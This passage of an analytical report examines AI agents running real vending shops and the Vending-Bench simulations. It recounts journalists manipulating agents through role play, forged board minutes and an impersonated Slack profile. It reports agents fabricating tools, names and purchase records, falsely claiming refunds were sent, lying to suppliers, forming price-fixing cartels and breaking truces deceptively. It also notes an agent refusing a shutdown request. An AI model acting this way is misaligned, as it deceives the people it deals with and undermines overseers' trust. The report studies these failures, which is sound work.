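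His objection is stronger against the claim about middle managers. Anthropic's test for adoption is whether an AI can match a person at a lower cost, but no person ran the same refrigerator for comparison, and Anthropic published neither the cost of the model nor the hours Andon Labs spent on the shop. Middle managers also spend much of their time directing other people. Claudius did a simple form of this when it sent people to restock shelves, but its best-documented dealing with a worker was a complaint that cited an invented phone call.

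Anthropic's forecast that the failures could be fixed has held up better than its critics expected, at least for a small shop. Petersson told Fortune at a conference that six months after its launch, the office machine was doing so well that it had become a bit boring (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). By June 2026 he doubted that humans could do much better, but he has an interest in that conclusion and offered no human results for comparison.

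Shane had argued that the underlying problem would persist, because anyone good at telling stories can talk a language model into a different story. A shop can make a profit and still have this weakness, so Petersson's report does not refute her. Before the conference where Petersson spoke, about 25 Fortune journalists had tested Vendo, a newer Andon Labs agent, by asking it to buy supplies for attendees. It rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper meant to make a request look official. But when dozens of requests arrived at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded in its notes that it had obtained items it had not yet bought.

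## What made the shop profitable, and why could customers still exploit it?

By December 2025, when Anthropic published its second report on the shop, the shop rarely lost money in a given week. Claudius ran on newer models, could see what it had paid for its stock, and had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. It still agreed to absurd deals when customers pressed it. In a newspaper's office that autumn, reporters twice persuaded it to make everything free.

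### Better information and a compulsory check

In the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Neither model had special training in shopkeeping, and the developers added no new filters to block manipulation, but they gave Claudius better tools. The table pairs each tool with the earlier problem it could help with.

| New tool | What Claudius could do with it | Earlier problem |
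|---|---|---|
| Purchase costs in the inventory system | See what it had paid for each item | Selling tungsten cubes below cost |
| Web browser and deeper search | Compare suppliers, check prices and delivery times | Quoting prices without research |
| Payment links | Collect the money before ordering | Sending customers to an invented account |
| Customer-records software | Track customers, suppliers, orders and deliveries | Complaints about missing orders |
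| Reminders | Return to unfinished tasks | Announcing plans and dropping them |

Claudius still had no means of paying suppliers, so a person had to agree to each purchase.

The developers also told Claudius to use its research tools whenever a customer asked for a new product. In phase one it had tended to reply at once with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. Doing the research first made prices higher and waits longer, but Anthropic ranks it among the changes that helped most. The company said it had rediscovered that bureaucracy matters, because checklists preserve what an organisation has learned. A language model may need them even more than an employee does. In phase one Claudius announced a plan to end discounts and dropped it within days, but it receives a standing instruction at every step.

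Dividing the work among agents also helped. Backlund told Latent Space that a single agent might have to jump between ten Slack conversations, each about a different order. In phase two, separate branches of Claudius handled separate conversations and shared some memory, so they still seemed like one agent to customers. A new agent, Clothius, took requests for branded clothing and gifts. Its most popular custom product was an Anthropic stress ball, and many of its products made a decent profit. It even made money on some tungsten cubes, and doing so became much easier after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine to engrave them. Clothius also sold shop-branded hats very cheaply, and Anthropic was not sure why.

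Nobody can tell from these results how much each change contributed, because Anthropic kept adjusting the set-up while it upgraded the model, installed a second machine in San Francisco and opened sites in New York and London. Employees had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals after months of doing so, so it could have given fewer discounts even if it was as easy to persuade as before. Running the old model with the new tools for a month, and then the new model with the old tools, would have helped to separate the causes.

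### What the profit charts leave out

Anthropic's chart of profit over time combines all locations, so a good week in San Francisco could hide a loss in London. The company also acknowledged that the shop could not yet reliably profit from even its most popular items. The Decoder described the business as now profitable, which is a fair reading of the chart, but Anthropic did not list the costs it subtracted to calculate profit.

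Other people covered several costs that an independent shop would have to pay. The machines stood in Anthropic's offices. Andon Labs built the hardware and software and kept the shelves stocked, and two people stocked the machines in their own offices. Staff also had to get the agents out of bad deals, and someone had to pay to run the models, which sometimes messaged each other all night.

The shop's revenue target suggests it had little room for such costs. In a message to Claudius, another new agent, the shop's "CEO", celebrated a day's revenue of $408.75 as 208 per cent of the target, which puts the target at about $197. At the CEO's minimum margin of 50 per cent, a day that just met the target would bring in about $98 in gross profit. At the $25 an hour that the invented snack shop paid, that would cover less than four hours of human help, with nothing left to pay for the models.

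### A supervisor with the same weaknesses

Petersson told Latent Space that he and Backlund added the CEO because Claudius was not putting the shop's finances first. They instructed the new agent, Seymour Cash, to prioritise profit above all. It set Claudius targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and required Claudius to get its approval for every financial decision. Its figures were not always reliable. In one message, it reported revenue of $2,649.20 towards a quarterly target of $15,000 but put the remaining gap at $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low.

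After Seymour took over, the number of discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and a refund usually costs far more than a discount. In the invented snack shop, a 25 per cent discount on a $3.00 snack costs the shop 75 cents, while a refund costs it the full $3.00, as much as four discounts. If the customer has eaten the snack, the shop has also lost the $1.80 it paid for it.

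Whether Seymour saved money therefore depends on how common discounts and refunds were before. At $0.75 a discount, cutting discounts by 80 per cent saves $0.60 for every discount the snack shop had been giving. At $3.00 a refund, tripling refunds costs another $6 for every refund it had been giving. The shop gains only if it had been giving more than ten discounts for every refund. Anthropic did not publish these counts, and some of the refunds may have been owed to customers whose orders never arrived. Anthropic thought the business may have started making money in spite of its CEO.

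Seymour refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many, a rate of about 89 per cent. This made Seymour a weak control on an agent that gave too much away. The rate may understate Seymour's influence, however, since Claudius may have refused some customers itself because it expected Seymour to say no.

Seymour and Claudius ran on the same model, and Anthropic observed that they shared many blind spots. A second check is most useful when its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If Claudius wrongly accepts one bad request in ten, and a supervisor independently makes the same mistake one time in ten, only one bad request in 100 gets past both. But if the supervisor approves eight-ninths of the bad requests Claudius accepts, nearly nine in 100 get through. These rates are hypothetical, because Anthropic did not report how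 many of Seymour's approvals were mistakes.

Seymour also heard about customers from Claudius, which they had already persuaded. According to Backlund, Seymour would begin by enforcing the margins, Claudius would explain that a customer was in a difficult situation, and Seymour would agree to an exception. After enough messages, the two agents would hold the same view. A supervisor that saw only the price, the cost and the proposed discount would have had less reason to make exceptions, though it might also have refused some refunds that the shop owed.

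Long conversations between the two agents made matters worse. Staff sometimes woke to find that the agents had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". In one exchange, Seymour said that 12 hours and 47 minutes of work had produced $527 and an "infinite pipeline across 4 continents". Anthropic compared this to a pattern it had already seen in tests of Claude 4 models, and eventually stopped it with firmer prompts. Petersson guessed that as the agents' own messages filled the context window, the instructions to be a ruthless executive had less influence and the models drifted back towards the behaviour they had learned in training.

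Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) describes a case in which this kind of language interfered with an agent's work. Customers were asking for refunds, which Andon Labs staff handled by hand, and the staff had not responded for some time. A human CEO would probably have told the customers to wait, but the CEO agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, began to write about a "nuclear payment apocalypse" and created many useless notes and tasks. In extreme cases, agents that wrote this way stopped using their tools efficiently.

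### Onions, gold bars and a false vote

An Anthropic product engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour responded enthusiastically, found wholesale prices of 50 to 80 cents a pound, and offered 400 pounds at the midpoint, 65 cents, for a total of $260. The engineer would buy the onions elsewhere in January. If the price had risen, the shop would pay the difference, and if it had fallen, the engineer would pay the shop.

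The shop would therefore sell no onions and earn no margin. If the price was 80 cents a pound, it would owe the engineer 400 × $0.15, or $60, and if the price was 50 cents, the engineer would owe it $60. The shop charged nothing for taking this risk, although Seymour's rules required a margin of at least 50 per cent. The agreed price was an average of current quotes, not a forecast for January, so a customer who had reason to expect onion prices to rise could bet against the shop at no charge.

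The contract was also illegal, because a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. Another employee pointed this out, and Seymour cancelled the contract and apologised. Few human shopkeepers would have known the law either. Giving away a free bet is the more worrying mistake for an owner, because avoiding it takes no legal knowledge.

Employees also tried to buy gold bars below the market price to resell them. Gold has a public price and plenty of buyers, so anyone who got a discount could easily turn it into cash. Anthropic mentions only attempts and gives no figure for any losses.

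Claudius also handled shoplifting badly. When an employee reported seeing several people take things from the fridge without paying, Claudius asked what they had taken so that it could message them and demand payment, though it had no way to identify them. It then tried to hire the employee as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When a colleague objected that Claudius had no authority to employ anyone, it replied that the CEO would have to approve the job anyway.

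The CEO agent got its name after a chaotic election, which Andon Labs had asked Claudius to hold among employees. Petersson told Latent Space that one employee claimed to have heard from Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, that everyone at Apple supported his suggestion. Claudius counted 164,000 votes for it and called this "revolutionary for democracy". Another employee claimed that a whole section of Anthropic had voted for "Big Dawg", a name suggested by a colleague, Mihir, and then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir". Claudius seems to have lost track of what people were voting on, and announced that Mihir was the actual CEO.

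Accounts of how this ended differ. Anthropic reports that the project's overseers had to take control back from Mihir, while Petersson recalled that the human CEO resigned the next day. Either way, Claudius had accepted claims about absent voters without evidence. An online form that allowed one answer per employee would have prevented both tricks, even if the model's judgment had been no better.

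In both the onion deal and the security job, a single remark from a sensible colleague made the agents back down. This was lucky for the shop, but it means the agents followed good advice about as readily as bad, so the shop's decisions depended on who was in the conversation.

### Three weeks in a newsroom

As Anthropic's employees lost interest in tricking Claudius, the company looked for people who would try harder. The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), by Joanna Stern, describes a three-week trial that began in mid-November. The machine was a cabinet with a large fridge and a touch screen for payment. It had no locks or sensors. Stern stocked it, recorded what was inside and fixed a security camera to the top. Claudius started with $1,000. It chose the products, set the prices and bargained with journalists over Slack.

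| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| CEO agent | None | Seymour Cash |
| Buying stock | A person approved each purchase | Claudius could place orders of up to $80 |
| In use | About a week | The rest of the trial |
| How everything became free | Role play, then an invented company rule | Forged board papers |

The first version was strict while only a few people could talk to it, before Stern opened the Slack channel to nearly 70 journalists. It refused to order a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions", turned down cigarettes because they require a licence, and raised concerns about selling underwear in an office.

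Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, tried to convince Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962 in the basement of Moscow State University. After more than 140 messages, Claudius announced an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-for-All", during which everything would be free for two hours on a Monday. It presented the event as an experiment in supply and demand without prices. Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, then told Claudius that it was breaking a nonexistent company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat. He demanded that it stop charging for goods, after which every price dropped to zero.

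Around the same time, Claudius agreed to buy a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes", along with a live betta fish and bottles of wine, and gave them all away. It offered to buy stun guns, pepper spray and cigarettes. It also told one journalist that it had left cash for her beside the machine, and Stern found her looking for it.

By then Claudius was more than $1,000 in the red, according to Stern, although her headline puts the loss at hundreds of dollars. The newspaper returned the PlayStation, which may explain the difference. The rules for this version required Stern to approve purchases, so she seems to have approved the console. A normal owner would have refused, but Stern was testing the agent and had good reason to let it make mistakes. The size of the loss is therefore a poor guide to what an ordinary business would lose.

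In the second version, Seymour ended the free promotion, and Claudius at first went back to refusing price cuts and special requests. Long then returned with a forged document describing the business as a public-benefit corporation whose purpose included "fun, joy and excitement" for the newspaper's staff. She also supplied minutes of an invented board meeting that had suspended all for-profit sales and Seymour's authority to approve decisions.

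Claudius recognised the trick and warned Seymour that the minutes appeared to be fabricated, calling them an attempt to take over its position. Seymour sensibly replied that Long must get one of four named people to confirm the meeting, and that its own authority stood until then. After the two agents discussed it further, Seymour accepted the board's decision, and everything was free again. Stern mentions no confirmation from any of the four. One of them was apparently Barry, who had talked the first version into charging nothing, so Seymour's check might have failed anyway.

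The newer version recognised the fraud, an improvement on accepting an invented company rule, but the result for the shop was the same. The better model and the new CEO arrived together, so the trial can't show which helped more. It does show the value of fixed limits. If the $80 cap on orders worked as Stern describes, no forged document could have got the second version to buy a PlayStation on its own, but no similar limit stopped it from cutting its prices to zero.

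Stern saw a complete disaster, but Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangers, told her that he saw every failure as something to fix. He thought earlier models would have done far worse and expected a model like Claudius to make its owner a lot of money one day.

The newsroom was an unusually hard test. The journalists could gain free snacks and a good story, they lost nothing if an attempt failed, and one success was enough to make the entire stock free for everybody. Even a very resistant agent would probably give way. If each attempt had only a 1 per cent chance of success and 70 people tried twice each, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.99¹⁴⁰, or about 76 per cent.

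Ordinary customers do bargain, even if they might not forge board minutes. In Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, a clerk at a shop that Andon Labs opened in 2026 said that the most consistent thing customers did was ask the agent for a discount.

### What happened at the other machines

By August 2025, Andon Labs had run its seven machines on six language models and served more than 500 people. Sales totaled just over $14,000, or about $2,000 a machine and $28 a customer. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from the company's staff.

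This evidence is broader than Anthropic's but probably overlaps with it. In both reports the business is called Vendings and Stuff, and a CEO agent writes about its "empire". Some of their findings may come from the same incidents, so the reports shouldn't count as independent studies.

The most expensive promise came from an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4, which had started a "Happy Hour" with everything priced at $1. A customer asked to buy credit for later, and the agent offered $50 of credit for $1. A second customer, whom Andon Labs calls Ben, asked for 1,000 of these credits for $1,000. The agent first understood this as $1,000 of credit for $1,000. Ben asked it to do the maths correctly, and it agreed that he should get $50,000 of credit. It then let him pay out of the credit he was buying.

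Andon Labs put the loss at $49,000. During the same Happy Hour sale, the agent accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck at $1. When a customer later asked whether the sale made financial sense, the agent added up the orders, found that the goods would cost about $493,000 and bring in $40, and asked Andon Labs for help. It then cancelled orders from the sale, so it probably avoided most of these losses.

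The agent had been putting two scores at the top of every message, one for the customer's "trust" and one for "business", because a customer had asked it to. Ben got ten out of ten on both from his first offer, and his scores stayed there while he talked the agent into a far worse deal. Andon Labs thought the agent gave far more weight to these scores than to profit. Its messages had no comparable running figure for profit, and a customer had in effect given the agent a different goal.

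At another machine, somebody copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded the agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. Agents could see only a user's name, so they couldn't distinguish between two people with the same name. A person had to complete each purchase, and no order went through. A human check also stopped an agent from emailing MIT to license new algorithms for a customer who claimed to have $1 million to spend.

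Models from OpenAI made things up to satisfy people. GPT-5 told Backlund that it used a program to fill Amazon shopping carts for a person to approve. The program did not exist, but the model supplied its name and inputs when he asked for them. A smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, claimed that a team of specialists reviewed its prices. When Petersson asked for their names, the model wrote in its reasoning that it should not fabricate real names, but then chose four names anyway. Andon Labs found that in practically all the deception it saw, an agent invented something to please a customer.

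The company used other language models to monitor for such behaviour. Each check covered a short, overlapping stretch of messages without the rest of the record, which was often too little to establish whether a statement was true. Staff therefore periodically ran a reasoning model on longer stretches of the history. This is manageable for a business with a few dozen sales a day, but it adds another running cost that is not included in the sales figures.

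### Does helpfulness training explain it?

Anthropic and Andon Labs both blame much of this on training models to be helpful assistants. If they are right, an agent's mistakes should mostly favour whoever is talking to it, and reminding it of the owner's interests should help. The safety report supports both expectations. The agents gave discounts despite instructions not to, and quoted prices that were too low. Their decisions improved when staff or friendly customers reminded them to make a profit and to consider whether a plan was feasible. The invented shopping tool and pricing team show that the tendency isn't confined to Claude.

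Seymour approved most requests for leniency, even though its designers had told it as forcefully as they could to make a profit. Petersson's hypothesis about such agents is that "deep down they are still helpful assistants".

The agent behind the $5 MacBooks believed it was dealing with someone from Andon Labs, whose instructions it had good reason to follow. A ruthless agent with the same software would have been fooled too, so helpfulness can't explain the mistake. Claudius was also open to false votes and forged minutes because it could not check who had voted or who sat on a board. A human manager in doubt could phone a director or walk over to someone's desk.

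Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested another cause for what happened at the newspaper. Claudius's context window may have filled up with conversations and instructions until it lost track of its goals and rules. That could explain the first version, which was strict when few people were talking to it and gave way after hours of argument. It fits the second version less well. Claudius had just identified the forgery, and Seymour had just set a condition for believing it, so those facts were probably still in the context window when Seymour gave in. It seems more likely that repetition persuaded Seymour. Sinha and colleagues found that mistakes already in the record affect what a model writes next. Similarly, a long discussion of whether the board might be right makes giving in more likely.

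An experiment could help separate these explanations. Andon Labs could give Barry's fake rule or Long's minutes to many copies of the agent, some with an empty history, some with a long but harmless one, and some with the newsroom's actual messages. If the copies with an empty history complied as often as the others, a full context window could not be the main cause. Running the same messages through models with different training would test the helpfulness explanation. Neither company has published such a comparison.

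In phase one, Claudius gave in over money but kept refusing dangerous goods. It was less firm in the newsroom trial, where it rejected cigarettes at first but later offered to buy them, along with stun guns. Graham said the model in this trial had fewer safeguards than the public versions of Claude, which may partly explain the change.

In Andon Labs' simulations, Claude Opus 4.6, a more recent model, promised a customer a refund but didn't send it, to save a few dollars. So a general-purpose Claude model doesn't always put the customer first, although the simulated customer, unlike the shop's real ones, couldn't spend hours arguing with it in Slack.

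Helpfulness training probably best explains why the errors so often favoured customers. Their cost depended more on the software around the model. A minimum price in the checkout system would have kept the newsroom's snacks from becoming free, no matter how accommodating Claudius was.

### After the second phase

Petersson told Fortune that the office machine was doing very well within six months, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier reports. Six months after the March 2025 launch would be September, only weeks after his own company wrote that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit. In 2026, however, he and Backlund told Latent Space that the shop was running on the latest Sonnet model and making money, and that Claudius had become less likely to quote prices that were too low.

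The two agents also divided the work better. Seymour now ran new projects, such as a "mystery box" for sale, while Claudius handled daily requests, so the shop relied less on one agent to restrain the other. They still got in each other's way. Seymour once told Claudius not to buy an item because Seymour would buy it, but Claudius was already at the checkout and completed the order before reading the message. Seymour replied that this was the third time Claudius had ignored its orders and that they would have to talk about Claudius's job.

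Vendo, the agent that Fortune's journalists tested before a conference in June 2026, was harder to fool than the newsroom's Claudius had been. Lichtenberg reports that it spotted a forged letter and refused to buy firearms or marijuana. But it lost track of several orders, then bought everything in a rush the night before the event, and the goods arrived barely in time. Petersson said it worked very well on a single task but became overwhelmed by a hundred at once.

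One journalist asked Vendo to shut itself down and hand control to a human, and it refused. This was arguably right, since a customer had no authority over it, but it would have been wrong if its owner had asked. An agent that can't verify who is writing to it will sometimes obey impostors or disobey the people in charge. Making it more stubborn means it obeys fewer impostors but disobeys the people in charge more often.

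Other businesses may soon face these problems. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Andon Labs began offering outsiders Pion, the platform behind its own shops, as a research preview with a waiting list. Pion can give an agent access to email, a telephone, a web browser and a bank account. Its users will have to decide which payments still need a person's approval, the check that stopped the $5 MacBook sale.

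## Do agents that earn more in simulation also behave worse?

Agents that earn more in simulation don't reliably behave worse. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation that Andon Labs released in November 2025, several high-earning agents lied to suppliers, ignored customers who asked for refunds and agreed with rivals to keep prices up, whereas the agents in the office shops mostly gave money away. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra held the earnings record in September 2026, and Andon Labs reports that it never lied. Anthropic's Fable 5 formed cartels and still earned less than an older Claude model.

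### What Vending-Bench 2 added

In the first Vending-Bench, suppliers dealt honestly and the agent's main difficulty was to keep going. Andon Labs made the second version harder by adding problems it had encountered with its real vending machines. Suppliers can quote unreasonable prices, or offer one deal and then try to switch to a worse one. Even honest suppliers bargain for as much as they can get. Deliveries can arrive late, a trusted supplier can go out of business, and customers can write at any time to demand a refund.

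The agent still starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for its location, but it now trades for a full simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The software ends an attempt early only if the agent fails to pay the fee for more than ten days in a row. Andon Labs also gave the agent better tools for notes and reminders.

The score is now the money balance, and the instructions tell the agent that nothing else counts. Unsold stock no longer adds to the score, so the agent should reduce its stock in the final weeks.

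Trusting agents do badly under these conditions. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, GPT-5.1 in one attempt paid a supplier before settling what it was ordering, and the supplier had gone out of business. The model also paid $2.40 a can for soda. A later Claude model paid $1.35 for a soda in one attempt and still thought it could do better.

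As in the first version, a language model writes the suppliers' emails. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a paper on a rival simulation, points out that this makes attempts differ, since the same request may get a discount in one attempt and a refusal in the next. Another benchmark, YC-Bench, avoids this by using fixed rules to decide how clients respond to a simulated start-up, but its agents have no suppliers to bargain with.

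### Record scores

The table lists the models that have held the record in the solo test, in which one agent runs one vending machine without competitors. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* gives the score for Gemini 3 Pro. The newest score comes from *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a post by the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元. The other scores come from Andon Labs' ranking.

| Model | Record by | Average final balance | Published margin |
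|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | $5,478 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | $8,018 | ± $1,367 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | $10,937 | ± $1,181 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | $11,182 | ± $2,094 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $15,515 | ± $1,074 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | $16,484 | – |

The record tripled in a year, but not every step is a clear improvement. Opus 5 beat Opus 4.7 by only $245, far less than either model's margin, so five more attempts each could easily reverse their order. The same is true of the $970 gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra's lead over Opus 5 is much more convincing.

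Newer models also don't always earn more than the ones they replace. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports six attempts by each of three models released in September. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 and xAI's Grok 4.7 $10,537, while Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, almost $2,000 less than Opus 5. Fable 5.1 earned only $5,422. By mid-November its successor, Fable 5.2, had earned $9,628 and ranked twelfth, although it was among the strongest models on most other tests.

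These balances don't include the cost of inference. At list prices, inference for one simulated year cost $810 with GPT-6 Astra, $476 with Opus 5.5 and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. After subtracting these costs and the original $500, Astra gained $14,205 and Sol $13,824, which reduces Astra's lead from $1,087 to $381. Andon Labs leaves out the discount that providers usually give for text a model has already processed, so the real bills could be smaller.

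### How much could a good player earn?

Andon Labs estimates that good play could bring in about $63,000 a year. Epoch AI repeats the figure as what a strong human strategy could reach, and concludes that even the best models achieve only a small fraction of skilled human performance. But no person has earned $63,000 in the simulation. It is the result of a calculation:

$206 a day × 302 days = $62,212

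The other 63 days allow time to set up the business and learn from early sales. Andon Labs based the daily figure on the most profitable goods that models had found in early attempts. It assumed that a good player could bargain suppliers down to half price and work out the best mix of products from about 60 days of sales data.

The half-price assumption has a large effect on profit. Suppose a big bag of crisps sells for $6 and normally costs $3 wholesale. Halving the wholesale price raises the margin from $3.00 to $4.50. If the same proportions held across the whole machine and the player paid normal prices, the profit would fall from $206 a day to about $137, and the total to about $41,500.

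The calculation also assumes 302 equally good days. Such a run is unlikely because Vending-Bench 2 includes late deliveries, failed suppliers and refunds. Each week with an empty machine would cost $1,442. But the estimate could also be too low, since agents can sell more expensive goods than snacks. It is best read as a target that shows plenty of room for improvement. Gemini 4 Carbon's balance is 26 per cent of it. In September, Andon Labs' trend line showed the record rising by $822 a month. At that rate, GPT-6 Astra's successors would need almost five more years to reach the target.

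*MerchantBench* compares agents with people. Each agent runs an online shop for 365 simulated days, using 26 tools and a catalogue built from 98,843 real product records. Eight models, each with two sets of scaffolding, made 48 attempts in all. The best combination of model and scaffolding ended with 27.3 per cent of the human participants' average net assets.

That percentage is only coincidentally close to Gemini 4 Carbon's, since the two tests use different rules and models. *MerchantBench* came out in July 2026, before GPT-6 or Gemini 4. Its human results make it more plausible that a capable person could beat the models at this kind of work by a wide margin. They contrast with the first Vending-Bench, where two models had a higher average than the one person who tried it.

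The agents in *MerchantBench* survived the year but often stopped managing the shop properly. Some acted less and less, or kept checking only a few parts of the business. Others wrote a wrong assumption in their notes and relied on it for months. Many did not respond to feedback that arrived late, such as bad reviews and penalties. By contrast, Andon Labs found that its own top performers used their tools at a steady rate all year and kept finding good wholesale prices.

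*MerchantBench* can't show whether successful agents cheat more. It simulates suppliers as random events, so an agent has little to gain by lying to them. Shops that provide poor service do face refunds, bad reviews and penalties, which matters when comparing the results with those of Vending-Bench 2, where customers have less power to retaliate.

### Competing at the same location

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines side by side. They can email one another, trade goods and send money, but each is scored on its own balance. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, the agents know their rivals are AI systems but see human names instead of model names. Customers nearly always buy from the machine with the lowest prices.

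This gives the agents equally strong reasons to undercut each other and to agree not to. Suppose three agents buy the same drink for $1.50 a bottle, and customers buy 90 bottles a day, always at the lowest price offered.

| Prices | Daily profit of the first agent | Daily profit of each rival |
|---|---|---|
| All charge $2.15 | $19.50 | $19.50 |
| First agent charges $2.14, rivals $2.15 | $57.60 | $0 |
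| All charge $2.14 | $19.20 | $19.20 |

Cutting the price by one cent almost triples the first agent's profit until its rivals respond. Once they match the cut, all three earn slightly less than before and have the same reason to cut again, until the price approaches $1.50. An agreement to stay at $2.15 would prevent this, but customers would pay more. It would also be illegal between real American companies under the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing.

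Something very similar happened in July 2026, when Claude Opus 5 competed with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks that cost $1.50. Once the others had agreed, Sol charged $2.14. Overnight, Opus 5's water sales fell to zero, and the next day Opus 5 matched the lower price. Sol then asked the management to punish or disqualify Opus 5 for breaking the agreement, although Sol had broken it first.

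The management was only a mailbox that sent every agent the same automatic reply, which acknowledged the report but did not promise action, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

Opus 5 came second in this competition with about $7,000, behind Sol with about $7,400 and ahead of Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Several reports, including TechRepublic's and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), wrongly state that Opus 5 earned $11,182 against the other two. That figure is its solo score, which Andon Labs lists as $11,181.87. The mistake makes price-fixing look like the source of the record, but Opus 5 had no rivals to fix prices with in the solo test.

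### Refunds, suppliers and cartels

The agents' misconduct took several forms, and some were worth far more money than others.

Refusing refunds saved little money. Claude Opus 4.6, which had told a customer it had sent a refund when it had not, later listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successful strategies in a review of its year. According to Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models, Opus 4.6 put the savings at hundreds of dollars. Opus 5 did not lie to customers in this way, but it ignored many who had good reason to complain. In one attempt it reasoned that leaving their emails unanswered would save money and tokens and carried no clear penalty.

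Over six Arena attempts, Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds and GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655, a difference of about $108 an attempt, or 1.5 per cent of Opus 5's final balance. Sol still finished ahead. An owner who let an agent refund so little would risk the shop's reputation to save very little money, although the simulation doesn't seem to penalise this.

Agents can get much lower prices by lying to suppliers. Opus 4.6 got a 40 per cent price cut by telling one supplier that it was a loyal customer that bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from that supplier. It was also buying from competitors, and it placed only one more order with the supplier.

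Opus 5.5 was still using similar methods in September. It had paid $1.35 per soda, and its supplier had refused to lower the price to $1.00. Thirteen steps later, it told a different supplier that it currently paid $1.00, and the new supplier matched that price. Saving 35 cents per soda would be worth about $2,555 a year for a machine that sells 20 sodas a day.

In another attempt, Opus 5.5 reduced the prices it had paid by about 21% and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower prices "for months". It had dealt with that distributor for about three weeks.

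Models often misremember figures, so Andon Labs counts a false price as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window at the time or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up deliberately. By this standard, GPT-6 Sol was the first OpenAI model that Andon Labs caught lying to suppliers. The model also kept goods it had never been charged for and continued to sell stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 went further and wrote a policy in its notes of hiding duplicate shipments from the suppliers who had sent them by mistake.

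These lies may work better in the simulation than in real life. The supplier is a language model that has only the buyer's email to judge by. A real distributor might ask to see an invoice, already know what its competitors charge, or refuse to deal again with a customer who had misled it.

Agents treated their rivals worst. In its Arena attempt, Opus 4.6 persuaded all three competitors to fix prices, and the price of bottled water rose to $3. Futurism reports that Opus 4.6 also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied this months later. When some ran short of stock, it sold them chocolate bars at a large markup.

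Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found better behaviour two models later in the series. Opus 4.8 did not lie to suppliers or try to control rivals, and it fixed prices less often than its predecessors. When it did join a price-fixing agreement, it first considered whether another agent might report it, then raised its main drink prices by about 34 per cent. It also threatened a price war against competitors that undercut the agreed price.

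Much of the earlier behaviour returned with Fable 5. In one attempt it planned to make a competitor dependent on it for goods, so that the competitor would have to accept its prices. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five Arena attempts against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, in which only Fable 5 proposed price collusion. Opus 4.8 accepted some of its proposals, and GPT-5.5 accepted none.

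Five attempts are too few to establish how often a model does this, so Andon Labs also looked at other business simulations it uses internally. Fable 5 formed cartels in nine of 12 attempts and Opus 4.8 in four of 12. This suggests that Fable 5 is more prone to forming cartels but doesn't prove it, because a gap at least this wide would appear in about one in ten such comparisons even if the models were equally prone. Fable 5 also wrote about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude. That explains only part of the gap, because Fable 5 also tried to coordinate prices in a share of its emails more than twice as large as Opus 4.8's.

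Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena attempts and broke 11 truces. GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 one. TechFeed reports that in one case Opus 5 offered to end a price war while planning to keep cutting prices on its most profitable goods. Opus 5 also abandoned an agreement with Kimi K3 and did not disclose this for a week, while Kimi K3 kept to the agreement and lost sales to both competitors.

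However, the number of broken truces is an odd measure of bad conduct, because many of these truces were agreements to keep prices high, and breaking one gave customers cheaper drinks. An agent that fixed prices all year and never broke a truce would score perfectly on this measure but do customers more harm. Opus 5's willingness to deceive its partners is worrying for anyone who might make a deal with it, but its six cartels out of six are better evidence that it would break competition law.

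Opus 5.5, by contrast, considered colluding about 30 times in its four Arena attempts and rejected the idea each time, though it still lied to suppliers and refused refunds. Andon Labs had earlier noticed that Opus 4.8 usually turned down unethical plans because they might bring a penalty, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written about ethics and integrity. An agent that behaves well only to avoid penalties may stop when it decides that nobody is checking, as Opus 5 did with its unanswered refund requests.

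### Does misconduct explain the earnings?

The next table lists the models' solo scores alongside the conduct Andon Labs observed. Some of that conduct occurred in Arena, where models had more opportunities to misbehave.

| Model | Solo score | Conduct |
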